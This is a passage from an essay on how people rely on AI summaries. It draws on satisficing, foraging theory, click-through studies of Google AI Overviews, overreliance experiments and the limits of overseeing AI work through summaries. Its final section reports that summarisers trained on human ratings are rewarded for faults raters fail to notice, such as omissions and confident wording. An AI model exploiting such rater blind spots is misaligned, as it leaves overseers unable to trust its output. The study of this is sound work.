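To test this, researchers could write several reports of perhaps ten pages, each with one passage that should change the reader's decision, like the sentence on page 31 about testing. They would write two summaries of each report, identical except that only one includes that passage's point. They would randomly assign participants to four groups, each reading one of the two summaries either before or after the report and then making the decision. A fifth group would read only the report.

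All participants would have to spend the same minimum time on the summary and open every page of the report. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people may have been more likely to read the summary in one position than the other, and these requirements would prevent that. A short unrelated task before the decision would also help. Without it, people who read the summary last would still have it fresh in their minds, which could hide an anchoring effect.

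Suppose the four groups with summaries made the wrong decision at these rates:

| | Summary omits the point | Summary includes it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary before report | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Summary after report | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

The omission lowers scores by 30 points when people read the summary first and by 15 when they read it second. The 15-point difference would be the effect of order and the best estimate of anchoring. Comparing only the two groups given the bad summary would put the effect at 10 points, which is too low here because reading any summary first also helps people understand the report.

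If each person made one decision, an experiment with about 230 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The five groups would need roughly 1,150 people in total, fewer than Xu and colleagues recruited. But recruiting people to read ten pages carefully would be harder and more expensive than recruiting them to glance at a search page. Students or online volunteers may also read less sceptically than managers with a real decision to make, so at least some participants should have relevant experience.

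After the decision, researchers could show each participant the crucial sentence mixed in with invented ones and ask which had been in the report. If people who decided wrongly usually recognised the crucial sentence, they had read it but failed to use it. If they didn't recognise it, they had probably skipped or forgotten it.

The results would also show whether reading the source before the summary helps. If the omission did more harm when the summary came first, reading the source first would give people some protection. If it did equal harm in either order, changing the order wouldn't help, and people would seem to be counting the summary as evidence in addition to the report.

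## When does a reader decide that a summary is enough?

The order in which someone reads a summary and its source matters only if they open the source, and many readers never do. According to most theories of why, people stop when what they have seems good enough. Polish may affect that judgement, but stopping is still often the right choice, and a short calculation helps to show when.

### The first acceptable offer

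Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a rational person compares all the options and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence people could do this in complicated situations. They would have to know every possible outcome, put a value on each and, in most versions of the theory, know how likely each one was.

Simon suggested that people instead sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at their options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. His example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but he may have to answer each offer before he sees the next, so he takes the $16,000. Simon calls this $15,000 boundary an aspiration level. A year later he used the word "satisfice" for this way of choosing.

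A reader's aspiration level is how much she wants to know before she acts, and the summary is usually the first offer. Unlike the house seller, who can see how much each buyer is offering, the operations manager can't see how faithful her summary is, so she can only judge whether it seems satisfactory.

Simon thought aspiration levels rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they don't. By that logic, people who can get a decent summary of anything should become more demanding, and perhaps start asking for the evidence behind each claim. But he also thought some people respond to easy success by considering fewer options. Such readers might no longer consider opening the source. Simon offered no data on which response is more common.

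### The sufficiency threshold

Social psychologists later used a similar idea to explain how carefully people read. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) write that people can either think hard about a message's content or rely on obvious cues and simple rules, such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength". People prefer to rely on cues and rules because it is easier, but doing so usually leaves them less confident.

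The sufficiency threshold is how confident a person wants to be before she stops thinking or reading. If little effort leaves her less confident than that, she makes more effort until she reaches the threshold, provided she has the time and ability. Anything that lowers her confidence or raises her threshold should therefore make her read more.

In the founding experiment, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), Chaiken gave people a message with two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable communicator. People who expected to discuss the message's topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two. The communicator's likability made no difference to them, but it did affect people who expected to discuss a different topic. Chaiken took this to mean that people with more at stake paid more attention to content. But Chaiken and Ledgerwood list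 the number of arguments among the cues that people can use without much thought, so some of the first group may simply have counted the arguments.

Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the threshold more directly. People who thought the task was important read the message carefully in every condition, while those who thought it was unimportant did so only when the message conflicted with what they expected. The theory predicts this, because a surprise lowers a reader's confidence, sometimes below even a low threshold.

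If the same applies to summaries, readers with little at stake will look further only when something seems wrong. A manager who knows that no inspector visited might notice a false claim that an outside inspector approved the repair, but is much less likely to notice that a sentence about testing is missing.

The conclusion a reader hopes for may matter too. Chaiken and Ledgerwood note that people who want to defend a position tend to choose whichever simple rule supports it, usually while believing they are being open-minded. A manager under pressure to restart her sites might accept a reassuring summary but send a worrying one back with questions.

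### How polish could keep a reader from the source

Suppose a reader wants to be 80% confident before she acts. A plainly written summary leaves her 74% confident, so she opens the source. A polished version that is equally accurate leaves her 83% confident, so she acts without opening it.

A small gain in confidence can make readers stop at the summary only if they are already close to their threshold. Suppose 100 readers all want to be 80% confident, and their confidence after reading a plain summary follows a bell curve with a mean of 74% and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 27 of them will stop at the summary. If polish adds nine points to everyone's confidence, about 62 will stop. If it adds only 0.13 standard deviations, the effect that Reber and Schwarz found for print colour, about 32 will.

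Polished summaries may make readers confident enough to stop there without checking the source. This is an inference from separate experiments, neither of which tested it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations and more confident wording made people more confident in AI answers, and Maheswaran and Chaiken's results suggest that people stop reading carefully once they are confident enough. Researchers could test the inference fairly cheaply by giving people plain and polished summaries with the same content and counting how many open the source.

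### What people say about stopping

The threshold in these examples is a precise number, but people rarely mention one that precise when they describe their own searches. For *What is enough?* (2007), Prabha, Connaway and colleagues held eight focus groups with 78 university students and teaching staff in 2005 and asked how they had decided to end a thorough search. Some students stopped when they had the required number of sources or enough material for the required number of pages. Others stopped when they understood the concept or kept seeing the same information. Staff often mentioned deadlines, but for their own research some kept searching until they had tried every synonym they could think of or dealt with reviewers' comments.

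The study was small and relied on what people remembered about their searches, and Prabha and colleagues say their findings can't be generalised. They also describe research by Zach on senior arts administrators, none of whom had set a standard in advance. The administrators stopped searching when they felt comfortable with what they had or ran out of time. If readers of summaries also stop when they feel comfortable, polish can influence them more than if they had decided beforehand what they needed to know.

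AI summaries can satisfy several of these criteria even when the reader has learned little about the source. A clear summary helps a reader feel she understands the concept, whether or not the summary is faithful to the source. Repetition is a useful sign when the sources are independent, because they are unlikely to share the same mistake by chance. But if the engineers' repair of the fault appears in two AI summaries of the incident report, both summaries come from one document and may leave out the same line on page 31.

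People also stop searching out of frustration. Prabha and colleagues cite Kraft and Lee's "disgust rule", which says that a person gives up after seeing too many irrelevant documents. A reader might abandon a 40-page report for much the same reason, relying on the summary even though it hasn't fully convinced her.

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed a different account in 1999, which they called information foraging. They compared people looking for information to animals looking for food. An animal that has eaten most of the berries on one bush does better to move to the next than to hunt for the last few. Similarly, a person should leave a source when it yields less per minute than she could get elsewhere:

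rate of gain = useful information gained / (time spent getting to sources + time spent reading them)

Suppose the manager has ten incident reports, each with a summary. Each summary takes her two minutes to find and read and contains six useful points, or three points per minute. Reading the full report would take another 40 minutes and give her four more points, or 0.1 per minute. She gains 30 times as much per minute by reading the next summary, so she should read all ten summaries before she opens any report.

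Foraging theory can therefore explain why a reader who is only 74% confident might still skip the source, which the threshold alone can't. It also fits the Trip.com experiment, where users with AI summaries looked at more hotels in less detail. But the manager's calculation gives every point equal weight, and the fact that the engineers tested only one site may matter more to her than all the other points combined. Pirolli and Card used the term "information scent" for cues, such as a title or the text of a link, that help people guess what a source contains before they open it. A summary that leaves out the testing gives her no such cue to turn to page 31.

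### Finding one thing and missing the next

Since the 1960s, radiologists have studied a kind of error that may come from stopping a search too early. They call it satisfaction of search, because they originally thought that finding one abnormality satisfied the person reading the image, who then stopped looking. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her doctors found the cancer there but overlooked an abnormality in the left breast on the same mammogram. A later CT scan led them to a second cancer.

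In the most recent test, reported in *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people with no medical training to find semi-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each scene had zero, one or two faces, and people had an average of 30 seconds per scene. Some faces were easy to spot and others blended into the background. The researchers made three versions of the main scenes, with the easy face, the hard face or both, so the hard face looked exactly the same with or without the easy one.

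People found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when the scene also had an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one. People who usually kept looking longer after finding an easy face tended to find more of the hard ones (a correlation of 0.54), and their accuracy dropped less when there were two faces.

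Results were similar for 18 radiologists, who found the hard face 68.5% of the time when it appeared alone and 50.0% when it appeared beside an easy one. Hollingworth and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence because they had calculated that they needed about 40 people.

Earlier research gives less support to the idea that people miss things because they stop searching early. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, reviewed experiments with radiologists and with untrained people looking for letters on a screen. In one early study, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. In another, radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities, but they ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. They had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed,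 so they had mostly failed to recognise what they saw.

The two main rival explanations for missing a second target are that finding the first may lead people to look for others like it, and that keeping the first in mind may leave less attention for the second. Adamo and colleagues conclude that each explanation has some support but none accounts for all the errors.

The effect has held up better than its explanations, though early methods exaggerated it. Researchers compared all the hard targets that appeared alone with only those hard targets that people hadn't found before the easy one. This removed some of the easier cases from the second group. Correcting for this in one dataset reduced the effect from d = 1.63 to d = 0.95. Hollingworth and colleagues made a similar correction and still found that people detected fewer hard faces after an easy one than expected (46.2% instead of 55.4%).

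Even when people stop early, they may have a good reason. In the forest experiment, a third of the scenes with an easy face also had a hard one, compared with half of the scenes without an easy face. Someone who had found an easy face therefore had less reason to keep looking than someone who had found nothing. The participants didn't know these figures, but they may have picked up the pattern. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

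The analogy with summaries is loose, because radiologists have the whole image in front of them, while someone who stops at a summary hasn't seen the source. It applies better to a manager who opens the report, finds the passage about the repair on page 12 and closes it. She found what she knew to look for from the summary, so she may feel that she has checked.

### When checking pays

Simon's example of a seller helps show when stopping is a mistake. In an appendix, Simon worked out that the lowest price the seller should accept on any day is what he can expect to get by waiting. Suppose the seller is certain to get $14,000 tomorrow, and today's offer is equally likely to be $12,000 or $16,000. He would accept $16,000 but refuse $12,000 to wait for the $14,000, so he can expect $15,000 on average. Yesterday he should therefore have refused any offer below $15,000.

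A reader can reason in the same way about whether to open the source. Checking pays if it is worth more than it costs, where:

value of checking = chance of a material error × chance of finding it × loss avoided

Suppose a check costs $40 of the reader's time, and she would find a material error, if there was one, 60% of the time. When she misses one, it might be because she skims or because the summary has shaped how she reads the source.

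| Chance of a material error | Loss avoided | Value of checking | Does it pay at $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $60 | Yes |
| 5% | $500 | $15 | No |
| 1% (a mistaken belief; the true figure is 5%) | $2,000 | $12 | She thinks not, but it does |

In the second row, the reader is right to stop at the summary even though she knows that one summary in 20 contains a material error. So low click-through rates on AI summaries don't by themselves show that people are making a mistake.

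The same formula gives the confidence a reader should have before relying on a summary without checking it. Checking is worth its cost when the chance of a material error is above $40 / (60% × loss avoided). For a loss of $2,000 that is 3.3%, so she should stop at the summary only if she is at least 96.7% confident that it has no material error. For a loss of $500 she needs to be 86.7% confident. A threshold of 80% suits a loss of about $333, so a reader who always uses it will check too little for larger losses and too much for smaller ones.

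The error rate and the cost of an error can differ greatly between jobs. Fox and colleagues found errors in 31.3% of medical notes. If all those errors were material, a check with the same cost and success rate would be worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $213. If restarting an unsafe site would cost the operations manager's company $500,000, checking would be worth $300 even if only one summary in 1,000 contained a material error.

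Checking can also be much cheaper than $40. A reader confirming one fact can search the report for "tested" in a minute or two instead of reading it all. If this costs $2 and finds the error 30% of the time, it is worth $7.50 in the second row of the table, so it is worth doing where a full check isn't. But she has to know which fact to look for, and the summary may not have mentioned it.

### Why a wrong belief about errors can last

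The reader in the third row loses money because she is wrong about the error rate. Over 100 summaries, checking each one would cost her $4,000 and prevent an average of $6,000 in losses, so skipping the checks leaves her $2,000 worse off on average.

Simon's seller can correct this kind of mistake. If he doesn't know what offers to expect, he sets a high price, sees what buyers offer and adjusts. The reader can't do this unless she opens some sources or hears about the consequences of her decisions. She may blame a bad outcome on the engineers, or learn of it months later, and never connect it to the summary.

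A few checks may not correct her belief either. If the true error rate is 5% and she has a 60% chance of finding each error, she will find one in only about three of every 100 summaries she checks. If she checks 20, there is a 54% chance that she will find no errors. She will have spent $800 and may conclude that she was right. An organisation that pools checks from many readers could estimate the error rate far more accurately than she can.

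The calculation also assumes that the person who spends time checking is the one who would be harmed by an error. A doctor who signs an AI-written note without checking it saves her own time, but much of the harm from an error would fall on the patient. Skipping the check could therefore be reasonable for her as an individual even if it is a bad policy for the clinic.

### The case for shortcuts

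The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple shortcuts are often sensible, and not only because they save time. In 1996 he and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule for deciding which of two German cities is larger, using computer simulations. The rule goes through clues from the most to the least reliable, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and stops at the first one that favours either city. It ignored most of the available information but was about as accurate as statistical methods that used all of it. In Gigerenzer's view, whether a shortcut is rational depends on how well it suits the setting where people use it.

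In his chess example, Simon estimated that 16 moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible move, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions he tried. But he added that this works only if the player is reasonably good at noticing when a winning position has become a drawn or losing one.

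Readers of summaries often can't meet that condition, because they can't see what is missing. A top football team is a useful clue to a city's size because large cities are more likely to have one, whereas ease of reading is a poor guide to whether a machine-written summary is faithful. A reader has better grounds for stopping at the summary if she knows how often the same system has made material errors on similar documents.

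Gigerenzer's defence also works better when mistakes do little harm. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time is fine for choosing a hotel, where the worst result is a disappointing weekend, but a high average success rate offers little reassurance when a single failure could be disastrous. The colleague who only wants to know whether the engineers have identified the fault can reasonably stop at the summary, but the operations manager, who has to decide whether to restart three sites, should open the report.

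## How often do readers of AI answers open the sources, and what do they lose if they do not?

People rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. In a study of ordinary browsing, Google users clicked a source in an AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one, and a randomised experiment has since found that the summaries reduce visits to websites. Readers seem to learn less from a summary than from separate web pages, and they make many more mistakes when the AI is wrong. But it is harder to say how much they lose by not clicking, because most searches didn't lead to a click even before AI summaries.

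### What Google users do next

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses data from 900 US adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of them produced an AI summary. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
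|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew had the addresses people visited in March but not the pages as they saw them, so it ran every search again in April. Some searches that produced a summary in March would not have produced one in April, and vice versa. This puts some searches in the wrong group and probably makes the gap between pages with and without summaries look smaller than it was. Some links will also have changed, so a person who clicked a search result in March could appear to have left Google for an unrelated site. The click rates are therefore probably too low for both kinds of page. Pew counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, which might include switching to another app to answer an email.

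A bigger problem is that Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks when a shop closes only wants a time, so they are less likely to click, with or without a summary, than someone who types the shop's name and may want its website.

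*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a later paper by Pew's researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), used a statistical model that accounted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. People were still less likely to click a result, and more likely to end their session, when the page showed an AI summary.

But the gaps appear to be smaller for the searches that most often produce a summary, based on the model's published coefficients. With a summary, the odds of clicking a result were about 46% lower for a three-word search that isn't a question and about 21% lower for a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb. The odds of ending the session were about 60% higher for the short search and about 30% higher for the long question. The figures for long questions are rough, because the model estimated some of the differences between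 types of search imprecisely. Chapekis and colleagues also don't claim that the summaries changed people's behavior.

### Hiding the summary

An experiment from early 2026 provides much better evidence of cause. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 people in the United States installed a Chrome extension and used it for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups said they hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure.

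The extension detected when Google generated an overview, even if the extension then hid it. Google generated one in about 42% of searches. The other searches served as a check, because there was no overview to hide and the two groups should have behaved alike.

| Type of search | Measure | Ordinary Google | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
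| | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | Clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38% and increased the share of searches without a click by a third. These figures cover clicks anywhere on the page except on advertisements, so the few clicks on an overview's own sources don't make up for the lost visits. The paper is a preliminary draft, but a later seminar abstract by Agarwal (2026) gives similar figures of 39.8% and 34.5%.

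In the same table, among people who used Google as usual, searches with an overview ended without a click 22 percentage points more often than searches without one. Hiding the overviews removed 18 of those points. So most of the gap that an ordinary browsing study would find seems to come from the overviews, and only a little from the type of search. This makes Pew's comparison more believable, though Pew measured clicks differently and almost a year earlier.

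The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where over 80% of them appeared. In those searches, people made 0.32 clicks per search when they could see the overview and 0.60 when they couldn't. When the overview's place was lower on the page, they made 0.68 and 0.69. But Google chose where to put each overview, so the difference between positions may reflect the kinds of question people asked as well as the position itself.

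The extension sent a third group of 295 people to Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in a chat. Those who kept using it visited other websites much less than people using ordinary Google. But many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so the people who remained may have been unusually willing to rely on AI.

AI is not the only reason for low click rates. People never scroll to many of the links, and other Google features also answer questions on the page. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, as much as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website. That figure covers searches with and without AI summaries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries.

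### When people have more reason to open the sources

Someone searching Google may want only a quick fact. Two small studies looked at people whose tasks gave them more reason to open a source.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but had no instructions about its references. The students rarely used the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for Qwen, whose references the researchers rated the least accurate.

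The students seldom looked at the evidence for an answer, even though they were asked to judge its accuracy. They may have felt that they already knew enough about some of the subjects, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and nothing important depended on their judgements. Twelve students are also too few to give reliable rates for nine systems. We can't tell from their satisfaction whether they judged the answers correctly, so we don't know whether opening more sources would have helped.

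In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 30 social scientists and students searched a database of publications and research data, with ten minutes per search to bookmark anything relevant. Each person searched once with an AI summary of the top five results and once without. They opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

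This doesn't contradict the Chrome experiment. With 30 people whose clicks varied so much, Schott and colleagues probably had at most a 70% chance of detecting a 38% fall. Their result also fits the idea that summaries have less effect when people want documents rather than answers. One participant said the summary "gave me a starting point" but "didn't decrease my job at all."

People in this study could also judge a result without opening it, because the database showed part of each abstract on the results page. They had good reason to look beyond the summaries. Before the experiment, three of the researchers checked ten summaries by GPT-4o mini, the model used in the study, against the database's own descriptions and rated only five fully correct. Still, half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the version without, and seven had no preference.

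Schott and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues (2025) in which Google's overviews attracted attention but did not change click rates. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is probably a better guide to ordinary searching, because it followed people through two weeks of their own searches.

### What people learn from a summary alone

People who don't open the sources may miss a deeper understanding of the subject. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either a language model's synthesis or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it. In the first experiment, 1,104 people learned about planting a vegetable garden, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

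People who learned from AI summaries reported shallower knowledge than people who learned from web pages. They felt less invested in the advice they wrote, which was sparser and less original. Melumad and Yun found the same pattern when the core facts were the same in both conditions, so the amount of information can't be the whole explanation. They argue that people learn more when they have to find and combine the facts themselves, which a summary does for them.

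People still reported shallower knowledge when the AI's summary came with live links to web pages. This would make sense if they treated the links much as Google users treat the sources in an overview. The finding is also a reason to doubt that people learn as much from a summary with sources as from the sources themselves.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

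Length may explain some of that gap. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in AI explanations when they were longer. The AI-based advice in these experiments was sparser, so raters may have marked it down partly for being short. Their finding it less convincing does not show that it was less accurate.

PsyPost also points out that participants had little personal interest in the topics and their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Someone about to dig up her own lawn might well read past the summary. Writing advice for another person also takes more understanding than most searches require. A reader who needs only one fact loses nothing by not learning more about the subject, as long as the fact is right.

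### When the answer is wrong

Readers who don't open the sources may also lose the chance to catch a mistake. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested this with 90 people in the United States. Participants imagined that they ran a delivery service and chose between two SUVs five times. The better vehicle was always the one with more cargo space, measured with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. About half of the participants used a search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

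The first four choices involved popular vehicles that the AI tool usually got right. For the fifth, the researchers deliberately chose a vehicle it often got wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

| | AI tool | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
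| Right choices, first four pairs | 95% | 92% |
| Right choices, fifth pair | 47% | 93% |

When the tool's answers were right, it saved people about half the time with no significant loss of accuracy. When its answers were wrong, people mostly followed them anyway, which is called overreliance. Of the 30 people who asked only one question about the fifth pair, 23 got a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong vehicle. The cargo figure was suspiciously small for a large SUV, but nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again.

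Eleven people asked at least four questions about the fifth pair, and all of them chose correctly. They seem to have succeeded because narrower questions got better answers. The tool gave them correct figures throughout, so they were not catching its mistakes.

Whether the time saved was worth the mistakes depends on how often the tool fails. Suppose it fails like this on one choice in 20 and is as accurate as web search on the rest. Over 100 choices, people using the tool would save about three hours and make about 2.3 extra mistakes, or one extra mistake for every 78 minutes saved. Saving that much time is worth an extra mistake when choosing a film, but clearly not when buying a van.

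People in the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, even though the AI tool had just led about half of its users to a wrong choice. Similarly, Agarwal and Sen found that hiding overviews didn't change people's satisfaction with their searches. They interpret this as a sign that overviews bring little benefit to users. The finding is reasonable evidence that people didn't miss the overviews, but it can't show whether the overviews misled anyone, because misled readers may be just as satisfied.

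### Marking the doubtful numbers

The web searchers might have done better because they could see the original figures, or because the list of links prompted them to compare sources. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether color highlighting would make people recheck the AI tool's answers. The 120 participants used a tool built on GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability the model had assigned to each number. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red, a second group also saw the more probable numbers highlighted in green, and a third saw no highlighting.

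On the question where the tool tended to fail, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. People with highlighting did better mainly because they asked follow-up questions. The clearest comparison is among people who put the whole problem into their first question:

- Without highlighting, two of 19 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and two of 19 when it was wrong.
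- With highlighting, five of 24 did so on the question where the tool was reliable, and 15 of 31 on the one where it tended to fail.

The highlights therefore helped people decide which answers to check, rather than just making them generally suspicious. Unlike the readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, these people could act on their doubts, and many reached the right answer.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair of vehicles, so asking again was likely to produce the right answer. A real user who asks again may get the same mistake. The highlights also appeared on a mistake the model had made with low confidence, but models can make mistakes with high confidence too. Even with this help, more than 40% of people chose the wrong vehicle.

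GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are long outdated, and a current system may get the 4Runner right, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people go wrong with AI search today. They are better evidence of what people do when an answer is wrong, although users may have become more suspicious since 2023.

### Do few clicks mean poor judgement?

Many searches end without a click whether or not an AI summary appears, so the 1% figure doesn't show that nearly everyone trusts the summaries blindly. In Pew's data, around two-thirds of all searches ended with people going elsewhere on Google or leaving without clicking a result, and this was the most common outcome with or without a summary. In the Chrome experiment, 54% of searches that would have produced an overview ended without a click even when people couldn't see it. So about three-quarters of the no-click searches with an overview would probably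 have had no click anyway.

Many of those people presumably had what they needed. A person who learns from the results page that a shop closes at six has no reason to visit its website, and she is probably right to stop there, given the earlier calculation of when checking is worth the effort.

Readers can also open a page without checking what it says. Agarwal and Sen found that the lost clicks came mostly from the top three results, so many people would have opened one of the first pages they saw. Some would have compared it with other pages, but others would have believed it as readily as they believed the overview, and the page might also have been wrong.

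Clicks on cited sources also miss some of what people read. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied people's ordinary browsing and found that using language models was associated with greater individual exploration of the web. This doesn't show that the models make people explore more, since curious people may be more likely to use them, but it is evidence against the idea that AI users generally stop reading anything else.

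The finding that overviews reduce visits to websites holds despite these objections, because Agarwal and Sen assigned people at random and found almost no difference for searches without an overview. Melumad and Yun's results also hold, because they measured what people wrote and said they had learned, not how often they clicked, but these results apply mainly to people who want to understand a subject. Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment shows that overreliance can be severe when an answer is wrong, but they chose a question that the tool often answered wrongly, so their results don't show how often this happens.

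In 100 searches with an overview, about 18 end without a click because the overview is there. If one overview in 20 contained a material error, then by a rough calculation about one of those 18 people would have relied on a faulty summary instead of opening a page. The risk is small for one person looking up shop hours, but across billions of searches many people would rely on faulty summaries, some of them about medicines or money.

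The error rate in this example is invented, and neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen measured whether people ended up with the right answer. Researchers could test this with the same browser extension by giving people questions with known answers, including some that Google's overviews get wrong. They could then compare the scores of the group that sees the overviews with those of the group that has them hidden.

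## Can a person oversee AI work by reading summaries of it?

A person can catch some of an AI's mistakes by reading summaries of its work, but probably only a small share of the ones that don't show in the text. A reviewer can notice a claim that conflicts with what they already know, but can't tell from the summary that a line is missing on page 31. Even reviewers with the evidence in front of them overlook many errors. No experiment has followed people through the whole process of reading a summary, deciding whether to open the source and then checking it, so any account that combines processing fluency, anchoring and satisficing is an inference from studies of parts of that process.

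### Opening the source and noticing the error

If an error doesn't show in the summary, a reviewer has to do two things to catch it:

chance of catching an error = chance of opening the source × chance of then noticing the error

If she opens 20% of sources and notices half of the errors in them, she catches one error in ten.

Processing fluency and satisficing would affect the chance that a reviewer opens a source, and anchoring would affect the chance that she notices an error once she has opened it. The two chances multiply, so moderate effects on each can have a large combined effect. Suppose polish lowers the share of sources she opens from 30% to 20%, and reading the summary first lowers the share of errors she notices in those sources from 65% to 50%. She then catches 10% of all errors instead of 19.5%.

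A reviewer who has time to check only some reports will catch more errors if she can tell from the summaries which ones to open. Suppose five of 100 reports have a misleading summary and she has time to open 20. If she picks at random, she will open one of the five on average. If the summaries help her choose 20 that include three of the five, she will catch three times as many errors with the same amount of reading. But she would have to be good at telling misleading summaries from sound ones, and readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were only slightly better than chance at telling right AI answers from wrong ones.

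### What counts as reviewed

The label "reviewed" can mislead, as two ways of checking the same 100 reports show. One reviewer ignores the summaries, reads ten reports in full and notices 80% of the errors in them. Another reads all 100 summaries, opens 20 reports picked at random and notices half of the errors in those.

| | Reads ten reports in full | Passes all 100 by summary |
|---|---|---|
| Material errors caught, on average | 0.4 | 0.5 |
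| Reports that count as reviewed | 10 | 100 |
| Errors left in reports that count as reviewed | 0.1 | 4.5 |

The second reviewer catches slightly more errors, and she may also spot a few claims she knows are false. But her colleagues now believe that someone has checked every report. Suppose they look over any report that nobody has reviewed and catch 30% of the remaining errors. They would find another 1.35 errors in the 90 reports that the first reviewer didn't read, for a total of about 1.75. They would find no more errors after the second reviewer, because no report appears to need their attention.

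### Training a summariser on human ratings

The chance of catching an error also depends on who or what wrote the summary. Developers have often trained language models on people's ratings of their output, which rewards whatever the raters like, including text whose faults are hard to notice.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, developed an influential version of this method at OpenAI. They showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to score summaries so that the difference between two scores predicted which one people would choose:

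chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A summary that scores one point higher than another should beat it about 73% of the time. Finally, training adjusted the summarising model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier writing.

People preferred the trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Raters also found the trained models' summaries more accurate, more coherent and especially better at covering the important points. Summary length explained about a third of the larger trained model's advantage over an imitation-only model of the same size.

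These raters had the source in front of them, and it was only a Reddit post. The researchers also trained them, answered their questions and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgements. An earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers considered fairly poor. The reward model can learn only from what raters notice, so it doesn't penalise the summariser for omissions they overlook.

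Raters miss more errors when a text sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious style. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers marked a subset themselves as a better estimate of the truth. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that they had fewer.

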